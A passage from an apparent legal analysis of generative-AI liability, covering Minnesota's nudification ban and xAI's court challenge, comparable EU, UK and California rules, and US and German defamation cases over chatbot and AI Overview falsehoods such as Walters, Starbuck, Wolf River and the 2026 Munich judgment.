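It is less clear that the ban covers a nude nobody asked for. The user in the councillor's case wanted a picture of a library opening, so he did not use the app "to nudify" anything in the ordinary sense. The provider could also say that it did not nudify her "on behalf of a user", since no user wanted that. The victim would answer that the definition describes a process by its result, and that courts should not use the word "to" to read a requirement of intent into a statute that has none. The reference to an "original unaltered image" raises a second difficulty. The original is obvious if a user uploads a photograph, but if the system works from a name alone, the court would have to decide whether any existing photograph of the councillor can count. These points could decide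 a case about accidental output, though they matter little against a nudification app.

The law is also broader than the Take It Down Act because it borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh and the breast. Georgie Purcell's bared midriff would still fall outside that definition, but the Attorney General's Office argued that the ban applies when a tool takes a photo of a fully clothed person and shows them in a Speedo. On that reading, the law can cover pictures that show no nudity, so the state could use it against the swimwear edits that many women object to. That coverage is also xAI's best example of overbreadth.

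### xAI's challenge

xAI, which MPR News (2026) says now operates under the name SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page on a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, lists two legal theories, both under the First Amendment: that the law is overbroad and that it restricts speech because of its content. Section 230 is not on that list. The Minnesota statute contains a clause that leaves Section 230 as it was, so a provider could still raise that defence if the state or a victim sued over a particular image.

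xAI attacks the law as a whole, before the state has enforced it against the company. To win such a case under the First Amendment, it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. Minnesota argued that the company could not do this, because xAI's own figures for 2026 included more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material and 50,000 suspended accounts. The state also pointed out that many of the harmless uses xAI described, such as making colouring pages and restoring family photographs, are not covered by the ban at all.

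The parties also disagreed about what the law regulates. Minnesota argues that it regulates a tool's function, not speech, much as a ban on lock picks for breaking into bookshops would not regulate reading. It also argues that xAI cannot rely on its users' free-speech rights, because the company says it forbids them to make these images. The first argument is vulnerable because whether a tool breaks the law depends on what its pictures show, so a court could well decide that the ban concerns content. The court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose.

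xAI's complaints about breadth, and the replies, are easier to judge one at a time:

- **Consent.** At the hearing on 19 August, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves". Minnesota replied that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. That is true, but it does not explain why she should not use software. A better reason is that a tool has no easy way to check who is in a photograph or whether they agreed.
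- **Parody.** xAI gave the example of a male politician as a satirical, shirtless strongman. The state answered that parody is exempt because it is not realistic enough to mislead. Yet the test is whether the body seems to belong to the politician, and viewers could believe that while recognising the scene as a joke. The state also said the picture would be acceptable if made without automatic tools, which suggests that it would not be acceptable if Grok made it.
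- **Lack of fault.** xAI objected that the law punishes providers that prohibit nudification and enforce their rules. Minnesota replied that xAI "cannot play the proverbial ostrich", because it already identifies and counts the violations. This is a fair point about xAI, but it is really an argument that xAI knows what is happening. A law that required knowledge or recklessness could catch such a company and spare one whose product had misfired for the first time.

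Minnesota's strongest argument is that the alternatives are inadequate. xAI maintained that existing laws against sharing images, including the Take It Down Act, would be enough and would affect speech less. The Attorney General's Office compared relying on those laws to catching a leak in buckets instead of stopping it at the source. A picture can be removed only after someone has found it, and a criminal case needs an offender whom the police can identify and a court can reach. The office cited evidence that more than half of victims do not know who did it. It also argued that the injury occurs as soon as the tool makes the image, even if only the user sees it.

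The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the U.S. Justice Department supported xAI through a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without becoming a party to the case. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but objected that the Minnesota ban has none of the federal offence's limits concerning knowledge, consent and public concern. It gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but Minnesota's might. The department also warned that strict state rules could slow the AI industry, and cited executive orders calling for a single national standard.

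Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the law while the case continued. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), Frank found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He also reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue. AI Challenge Watch notes that the opinion did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and MPR News reports that Frank called the constitutional issues "complex". The decision therefore does not settle whether a state may impose strict liability on image tools.

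xAI appealed the same day. Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. The federal appeals court took a different view. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October that the court had temporarily blocked the ban, and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* likewise describes the law as on hold. The outcome is a little surprising because Minnesota had cited recent decisions of that court which insist on separate proof of irreparable harm even in free-speech cases. It may suggest that the judges took xAI's constitutional argument seriously, but a temporary block does not settle it.

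Providers that are not parties to the case cannot safely assume that the block covers them, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts should generally give relief only to the parties before them. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an order against him would not normally stop a victim from suing in a state court, which she can do if she or the company resides in Minnesota. The company could still argue there that the law is unconstitutional.

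Laws on other kinds of deepfakes have had mixed results in court. Fortune (2026) notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge. Lies about candidates are closer to the core of what the First Amendment protects than realistic nudes of private people, so California's defeat is only a rough guide to how courts would treat a law on such nudes.

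### General-purpose models and single-purpose apps

Minnesota's statute treats nudification apps and general image models alike, regardless of a product's main purpose or safeguards. The public loses almost nothing when a law closes down a nudification app, because the app has only one use. A general image model has thousands of uses, and its provider can make nudity rarer but cannot promise that it will never happen. At the August hearing, Dunn proposed that the law concentrate on consent and distribution and add a "safe harbor" for platforms that act in good faith.

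One reason to cover general models as well is that if a law regulated only apps that advertise nudification, users could turn to a mainstream product that does the same thing, and more people already have one on their phones. Grok Imagine's "Spicy" preset shows why a rule based on a company's stated purpose would be easy to avoid. Compliance also seems possible. Minnesota's lawyers told the court that xAI admitted it could selectively disable the feature, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before Frank ruled. But a company can comply by removing far more than the law requires, and users then lose lawful edits too.

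Minnesota's exemption for technical skill does not separate the two kinds of product well. It seems to protect traditional photo editing, and the state's lawyers named Photoshop as a lawful way to make a satirical picture. But Photoshop now includes generative tools, and Nine blamed one of them for Purcell's altered dress. A tool that fills in a body with no prompt requires less skill than Grok. Providers might also argue that a user who defeats a filter with a long, ingenious prompt has exercised technical skill. The exemption would then reward the most determined abusers. A court would probably resist that reading, but the words "directing, shaping, or controlling the output" could support it.

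The exemption may matter even more for models that anyone can download. The Next Web reports that, according to researchers, the tools behind nudification apps are often hosted on services such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. The Minnesota ban covers anyone who controls a website and lets users download software "to nudify" images. A hosting site could argue that it is exempt because setting up a raw model takes skill, but the exemption depends on the skill needed to control the output, not to install the software.

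California's AB 621 extends liability to businesses that support nudification, without making that liability strict. It expands an existing civil claim over deepfake pornography to cover people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, its creation or disclosure. If a company helps keep a deepfake pornography service running, for example by hosting it or processing its payments, the law presumes a violation once the company has continued for 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence of what the service does. Both victims and public prosecutors can sue. The law offers less protection against unintended output than the Minnesota ban does. It clearly covers a company that keeps supplying a nudification site after such notice, but a general-purpose provider whose model produces deepfake pornography by mistake has not knowingly facilitated it, so a victim would have to show that the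 provider recklessly ignored the risk.

The United Kingdom's offence for "purported intimate image generators" lets a prosecutor act against the supplier of a nudification app without tracing each customer or proving what each one wanted. The offence is much harder to apply to a general model, because almost any capable image generator can produce a nude if its safeguards fail. A court that treated every such model as an illegal generator would criminalise ordinary products for faulty filters, and the usual presumption that serious crimes require a guilty mind weighs against that reading.

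The European Union's AI Act already banned a short list of practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and the 2026 amending law known as the digital omnibus added AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the deal that the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached in May 2026, the ban covers systems intended to generate such material and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. A provider of a general-purpose model therefore does not break the ban merely because the model generates one non-consensual intimate image. The deal set 2 December 2026 as the date for compliance.

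That makes the European rule resemble negligence more than strict liability. It is fairer to a careful provider than Minnesota's law and gives companies a reason to invest in filters, since good filters count in their favour. But it leaves regulators to decide what "reasonable" means for a technology whose failure rates only the provider may know. In the councillor's case, Minnesota would need only the picture as evidence, if a court accepted that the ban covers accidental nudes. A European regulator would need the provider's test results, its complaint records and some idea of what competing products block.

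## Defamation in the United States: whose fault counts when a chatbot invents a fact

Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime gets no help from the laws on intimate images and will usually sue for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, one of the main American cases, a Delaware judge lists the elements under that state's law (Adams, 2026). The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant and cause injury. The defendant must have published it to a third party who could understand its defamatory meaning.

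Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local lawyer, and it answers that she went to prison for stealing from clients, although nobody has ever charged her with anything. The answer is false and defamatory, and it names her. In principle, publication is easy to establish, because one reader other than the lawyer is enough. The Take It Down Act is less clear on this point, since showing an image to a single user may not count as publishing it. In practice, the lawyer's problem is finding that reader. If she discovers the accusation by asking the chatbot about herself, she can prove that it produces the accusation, but not that anyone else has seen it.

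Sixty-five years ago, the lawyer would have had to prove little more. American libel law resembled English law until 1964, and a publisher could be liable for an honest mistake (Media Law Resource Center, 2023). The Supreme Court then made fault essential, so she now also has to show that the provider was at fault for a sentence that none of its employees wrote or read.

### How fault became a constitutional requirement

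In 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page civil rights advertisement that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that a public official who sues over a statement about his official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court worried that people who must pay for every honest error would keep quiet about things that are true.

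The Court soon extended this rule to public figures, such as celebrities and prominent activists. It held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness here means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to check is not enough. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more probable than not".

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned defamation of private people. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had killed. A magazine called Gertz a communist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that he was not a public figure and did not have to prove actual malice to win. States could set their own standard for such claimants, as long as they required some fault. Most chose negligence. The Court also held that juries could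 presume damages without proof of loss, or award punitive damages, only if the claimant proved actual malice. In 1985 it lifted that restriction for statements that don't involve a matter of public concern.

| Who sues, and over what | Fault needed to win | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, public concern | Actual malice | Actual malice |
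| Private person, public concern | Usually negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Usually negligence | Depends on state law |

Courts also recognise limited-purpose public figures, who count as public figures only on controversies they have joined. A gun-rights broadcaster might have to prove actual malice if he sued over a statement about gun politics, but not if he sued over one about his divorce.

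These rules limit legislatures as well as courts. A state that wanted to make AI providers strictly liable for false accusations on matters of public concern would have to find a way around *Gertz*. The rules could change, since two Supreme Court justices have criticized *Sullivan*, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *The Reality of Contemporary Libel Litigation*. But Techdirt, a technology-policy site, reports that the Court has declined to hear two cases that might have changed the rules.

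### Why the model's "knowledge" does not count

A claimant might argue that the chatbot itself knew the truth, because the lawyer's clean record may be in its training data and it may describe her correctly when somebody words the question differently. In *Sullivan*, a close parallel, the Times had news stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody checked them. The Court held that the stories did not show that the Times knew of the errors, because the necessary state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people in the organisation responsible for publishing the advertisement.

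If a newspaper does not know that a statement is false merely because its files contain the true story, an AI company should not be held to know it merely because the training data contain the truth. The same applies to web pages that a chatbot retrieves and then misreports. The claimant also cannot treat the model as one of the responsible people, just as a prosecutor cannot. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argues in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that malice depends on the company's state of mind, not the software's.

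The "brought home" rule also makes it harder to combine what different employees know. Adams explains that the claimant must prove actual malice in the individual or individuals responsible for the publication, not in the organisation as a whole. At a newspaper that usually means a reporter or an editor. When a chatbot answers a question, no employee reads the answer first, and it is unclear whether the editor's counterpart would be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who approved its release or the staff who handle complaints. None of them knows about the accusation when the first user sees it. A claimant therefore has to look for fault earlier, in how the company built the system, or later, in what it did once somebody complained.

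### Volokh's two theories

Volokh became interested in the problem in March 2023, when he asked ChatGPT about people in the news. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it generated a false claim that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, supported by an invented Reuters quotation. Its output also falsely stated that several law professors had been accused of sexual harassment. *Large Libel Models* (Volokh, 2023) describes two ways existing law could make a company liable for such answers.

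Under the notice theory, the victim tells the company that its chatbot's output is false and explains why. The lawyer in the example would send the provider the chatbot's answer and proof of her clean record. If the responsible staff read her letter and do nothing, and the chatbot repeats the accusation to another user, the company is publishing a statement that its own staff know or strongly suspect is false. That is actual malice, so public figures can use the theory too. It does not cover statements the chatbot made before the letter arrived.

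The design theory concerns what the company did before anybody complained. A private claimant can argue that a reasonable company would have taken a precaution that this one omitted, such as checking whether a quotation attributed to Reuters appears anywhere before showing it to a user. This theory covers the first victim as well as later ones. But it rests on negligence, so it does not help public figures, and on matters of public concern private claimants can normally recover only the losses they can prove.

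Volokh concedes that the design theory could be costly, since judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs are feasible, but he adds that they already face that difficulty with cars, medicines and surgery. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* raises the related worry that once courts allow some claims of this kind, many more will follow, sound or not. A provider has to pay lawyers even when a claim is hopeless, and a small company may find it cheaper to stop answering questions about people. That would protect reputations but deprive users of a lot of accurate information.

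The notice theory has a technical problem. A newspaper can delete a false sentence from its website, but a language model composes the sentence afresh each time, so there may be nothing to delete. A filter that blocks the lawyer's name next to "prison" will miss an answer that she "served time" or that "her clients never got their money back". Users can also reach the accusation without mentioning her, for example by asking for local lawyers with criminal records. Retraining may reduce the error but can't guarantee that it won't return in different words.

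James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him in May 2025 as a murderer serving a life sentence. He complained to Google several times from that month on. He says an Overview in June 2026 again described him as having a life sentence, and that others later called him a successful "drug/gun dealer" and a former "drug-dealing kingpin". Keene did go to prison, so the later statements may exaggerate something true, and a filter for the word "murder" would not have blocked any of those statements.

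A provider can instead block a name entirely. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when they contained certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented a harassment allegation. Blocking a name stops the falsehood, but it also blocks true information about that person and anyone else with the same name.

The notice theory can still work when a falsehood is hard to suppress, because actual malice depends on what the responsible people knew and did, not on whether their fix worked. Say the chatbot shows the accusation to 50 users a month. After the lawyer's letter, the provider installs a filter that catches nine answers in ten, so five users a month still see it. It would be hard to show that the people who installed the filter recklessly disregarded the truth. A provider that threw the letter away would not have that defense.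 The theory therefore helps the lawyer against a company that ignores her letter, but gives her little against one that tries and partly fails. She might still argue that it was negligent to choose that filter over a better one.

A real fraudster could send a provider the same letter the lawyer did, and the provider may be tempted to suppress whatever anyone complains about. Defamation law already offers some protection against this. Courts have long held that receiving a denial does not by itself make a publisher reckless, since guilty people deny things too. But that rule developed for reporters who had some basis for their story. If the provider looks into a complaint and cannot find any source for the accusation, the denial ought to carry more weight.

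### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the first of these cases to reach a decision on the evidence. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters, but ChatGPT replied that it accused him of fraud and embezzlement.

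*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a blog post by Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, describes how little effect the false accusation had. The journalist, Fred Riehl, sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, the group whose money Walters had supposedly taken, and he found the claim suspicious. He also knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

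On 19 May 2025 the Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence allows only one result. It gave three independent grounds, so Walters would have lost on any one of them:

- **Meaning.** No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as a statement of actual fact without checking it. Riehl himself did not believe it.
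- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of negligence, and the undisputed evidence showed that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss and was not asking for compensation for one. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and his admission also ruled out presumed damages.

On the question of fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The court replied that this would be strict liability. Negligence law is supposed to let defendants avoid liability by being careful, but every developer knows that its large language model will produce some false statements. If releasing a model with that knowledge were negligent, a developer could avoid liability only by not offering the product at all.

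That answers the argument Walters made, but he could have made others. Negligence law sometimes treats an activity as careless in itself when its dangers clearly outweigh its benefits, though it would have been very difficult for Walters to show that about ChatGPT. He could more easily have identified a precaution that OpenAI had skipped. That would not have been strict liability, since OpenAI could have avoided fault by taking the precaution. But the court found that he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had fallen short of it.

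OpenAI's expert testified that the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce invented answers and that its efforts led the industry. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says the judge adopted all of its arguments, including that a company which leads the industry and warns its users is not even negligent. Walters did not rebut the expert's testimony, so the court could hardly have found otherwise. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets them. It will therefore nearly always comply, while smaller companies may not be able to afford to.

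A better-prepared claimant could challenge such testimony with their own expert, who could cite Kalai and colleagues' finding that common tests reward guessing and argue that developers chose higher scores over a safer option. The developer would respond that a model that constantly declines to answer is much less useful, and a jury would have to decide which expert was right.

The ruling on actual malice is more secure. The court classed Walters as a public figure because of his large audience and his prominence in the gun debate. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer ChatGPT gave Riehl would probably be false, and he had not complained beforehand. *Walters* therefore didn't test the notice theory, though later claimants have based their cases on it.

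### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August, before any court ruled on the claim, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. He sued Google that October, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss that case.

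Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when he found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. Google was then folding Bard into the newer Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

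All 22 outputs he is suing over came after those two letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google's AI tools showed users claims that women had accused him of rape and sexual assault, that he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun. Four of the outputs placed him at the Capitol riot. Google did not contend that any of this was true.

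Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could win on them. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware requires only that recovery be "reasonably conceivable", which Adams describes as closer to possibility. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You*, a discussion between Volokh and Jane Bambauer, also calls the state's pleading rules unusually permissive.

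This low standard explains the most surprising part of the opinion, Adams's treatment of a user count that came from Google's AI itself. Starbuck relied on that count to allege that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to find that the chatbot habitually produced false statements and yet to accept this one as true. Adams replied that Google was asking her to infer that the AI's statements were never true. She wrote that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had reported the number correctly.

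The figure is very unlikely to be reliable. Unless Google had connected it to usage records, the chatbot had no way to count the people who had read its false statements about Starbuck, and it can invent numbers as well as criminal records. But Starbuck may not need the figure. He says that two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them, and Adams held that this was enough to allege publication of whatever those two had read. Starbuck will eventually have to identify them, which his own lawyer admitted could be a problem. Google's logs, if it kept them, would be much better evidence than the chatbot's estimate.

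Starbuck also alleged that the chatbot had admitted to a deliberate, engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but again declined to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The "admission" proves almost nothing about what anyone at Google intended unless documents or witnesses support it, because a user can prompt a chatbot to produce a confession to almost anything.

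The letters to the legal department are more important. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they identified. She held it was possible that the letters listed the same accusations and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did not. If Starbuck can prove that, he has a good case on the notice theory.

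Google answered that a letter to its lawyers does not put its engineers on notice. Adams noted that few cases apply the "brought home" rule to AI. She was not convinced that the responsible people excluded the legal department, since running such tools is "a team effort". Her view makes practical sense, because a victim can't know which engineer to write to, and a company should not be able to avoid knowledge by sending every complaint to an office that passes nothing on. But Starbuck still has to prove a particular person's state of mind. If the lawyers read the letters and the engineers never saw them, he may be unable to show that anyone who could fix the falsehoods knew about them.

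Starbuck may also have to prove actual malice for each statement. No one could learn from a letter about invented sexual assaults that the chatbot would later invent a shooting. His best reply is that Google's staff knew the system kept fabricating crimes about him. That is much more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes, and letting the system continue to answer questions about him despite that knowledge could well be reckless.

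The decision leaves the main legal questions open. Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. Google also did not argue Section 230 as a ground. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that a Munich court has already treated AI Overviews as Google's own words.

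Surviving a motion to dismiss is also a poor predictor of success. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* used a single paragraph to let Walters's case continue, and he lost 16 months later. In practice, Adams's ruling helps Starbuck by letting him demand Google's internal records and question its staff under oath.

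### What a disclaimer can do

Nearly every chatbot carries a warning that it can make mistakes. Providers argue that nobody who has read the warning would take an answer as fact, and that giving the warning shows they were careful and honest.

*Walters* supports both arguments. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, attributes the result to the disclaimers together with Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. These two facts should be considered separately because Riehl was an unusual reader. He had inside knowledge of the foundation and had seen ChatGPT make things up. A customer choosing a lawyer has neither advantage. Goldman observes that if disclaimers alone defeated liability, bringing this kind of lawsuit would be pointless.

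Volokh argues that disclaimers are not enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, an extract from his article, points out that a disclaimer cannot waive the victim's rights. Users may accept a provider's terms, but the person they ask about has usually not agreed to them. Volokh also maintains that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. That is surely right about how people behave. A landlord who reads that an applicant was convicted of arson might choose someone else without being certain it is true, despite a note that the answer may contain mistakes.

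*Large Libel Models*, Reason's index of Volokh's posts, quotes a warning that invented answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. A disclaimer written when a system was often wrong may therefore give less protection to the people the system describes as it improves.

Google took the opposite view in January 2026, when it told the federal judge in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers attached to them, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). That argument is awkward for Google because it places AI Overviews first on its results page. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

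Adams also declined to decide the point without evidence. She could not tell what Google's warning said, how prominent it was, or whether it appeared to the people who asked about Starbuck. She noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. A general warning is some evidence of good faith when the provider does not know which answers are wrong, but it does not make it honest to keep publishing a particular accusation once the provider's staff know it is false.

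In these opinions, judges have treated the effect of a disclaimer as dependent on the specific warning and the specific reader. It is doubtful that Delaware would follow the Georgia court even on a full record, at least on the relevance of the reader's own disbelief. Adams pointed out that Delaware does not require proof that the recipient actually believed the statement.

### Claimants with customers to lose

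Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

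Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract that month even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured him that the reports were false. The complaint also alleges that none of the web pages Google cited contained the accusation. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems able to show real losses.

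So far the courts have ruled only on whether the case belongs in state or federal court. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but a defendant must do so within 30 days of learning that enough money is at stake to qualify. Wolf River had sent a letter with the original complaint that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google argued that the letter did not start the 30-day period. In January 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, which appears to be the latest ruling. By then Wolf River's estimate of its damages had risen to between $110 million and $210 million.

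If the company needs to prove only negligence, it can use the design theory to argue that Google's system should have compared its summary with the pages it cited, a narrower and more practical demand than Walters's. Customers who cancelled contracts can also help prove publication by testifying that they read the accusation.

But Minnesota has an unusual rule for companies. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), its supreme court held that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. A report that the attorney general has sued a contractor for misleading homeowners probably meets that test. To use the rule, Google would have to persuade the court that it is a media defendant, which would be in tension with its argument in Keene's case that readers do not take its summaries as fact.

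The size of any award also depends on fault. Wolf River's letter claimed presumed damages as well as actual losses. Most states traditionally let a jury presume that a libel caused harm, but under *Gertz* the company would have to prove actual malice to get presumed damages if the statement involved a matter of public concern. If it proved only negligence, it could recover for the contracts it can link to the AI Overview, though Google would no doubt argue that some of those customers would have cancelled anyway.

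Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft shows another way a claimant can lose the chance of a public ruling. Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, sued in 2023 because Bing had merged his biography with that of a man with a similar name and a terrorism-related conviction. Each part of the answer was roughly true of one of the two men. In October 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. Arbitration is normally private, so later claimants might learn nothing even from an award in Battle's favour. The case also complicates Volokh's point that victims have not agreed to anything, because a person defamed by a chatbot may well have an account with the company that runs it.

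The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two lawsuits from 2026 that accuse AI systems of overstating allegations in real documents, rather than inventing them outright. It counts them as the eighth and ninth AI libel lawsuits in the United States. Courts know this kind of complaint from cases against newspapers, and they can compare the summary with its source line by line. A provider can automatically make the same comparison before the user sees the answer, so these claimants may find it easier than Walters did to name a precaution that a careful company would have taken.

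## Defamation and personality rights outside the United States

A lawyer whom a chatbot falsely accused of stealing from her clients would have an easier claim in Germany or England than in the United States, where she would have to prove fault. Without proof of fault, a German court can order the provider to stop repeating the accusation, and an English court can also award damages, although English law bars many minor claims on other grounds.

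| Law | Fault needed for an order to stop or correct | Fault needed for damages |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, personality rights | None | Intent or negligence |
| England and Australia, defamation | None for a main publisher | None for a main publisher; a distributor escapes if it was careful and had no reason to suspect |
| EU data protection | None | Presumed, but the company can disprove it |

German law protects reputation mainly through the personality right, which the courts developed from the constitution. Companies have a narrower version that protects their standing as businesses and employers.

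### The Munich judgment of May 2026

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to users who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and gave advice on how to respond. Google's system had confused the publisher with other firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

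The publisher and a subsidiary, which produces books and magazines on technology and history, sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied to the emailed copy that it could not process complaints at that address, so the two companies complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. The companies applied for an injunction, and on 28 May the regional court LG München I (2026) forbade Google to repeat eight claims about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

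The order rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which originally let owners stop interference with their property. Courts now use it to protect reputation as well. It applies to anyone who has caused an interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear one, and LG München I stated that fault is irrelevant. Ignoring fault is less harsh than it sounds, because the order governs future conduct and a company that has no right to spread a falsehood loses little when a court forbids it.

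Google mainly argued that it was only an "indirect" interferer, meaning that it had contributed to harm done by someone else. German courts impose lighter duties on indirect interferers. A search engine, for example, has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. LG München I held that Google was a direct interferer because the Overview was the company's own statement.

It pointed out that the Overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, with advice at the end. It also noted that Google had introduced the system and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. Above all, the Overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages, including the connection to the other firms. This last reason is the most convincing, because if no website made the accusation, Google cannot say that it was passing on someone else's. Control alone does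 not distinguish an Overview from an ordinary list of links, since Google controls its ranking algorithm too.

### Why the older rulings and the EU shield did not help

Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had declined to make search engines check pages in advance, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and they have no contact with the people who write the pages. LG München I replied that links already make the internet usable, so an Overview is a convenience. It added that Google could check an Overview against the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

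The 2013 ruling, on autocomplete suggestions, was harder to distinguish. The Federal Court of Justice had accepted that the suggestions were Google's own content, but still held that Google had to act only after it was notified. LG München I reasoned that a suggestion only helps to form a question, while an Overview provides an answer. That explains why an Overview can do more damage, but not why notice should matter for suggestions and not for Overviews.

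The judges wrote that a duty to check might arise only once somebody has pointed out a possible violation, though they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. They did not have to decide whether a complaint is required, because the publisher had undisputedly complained twice. The judgment is therefore weak authority for holding a provider responsible for a false answer that nobody has complained about.

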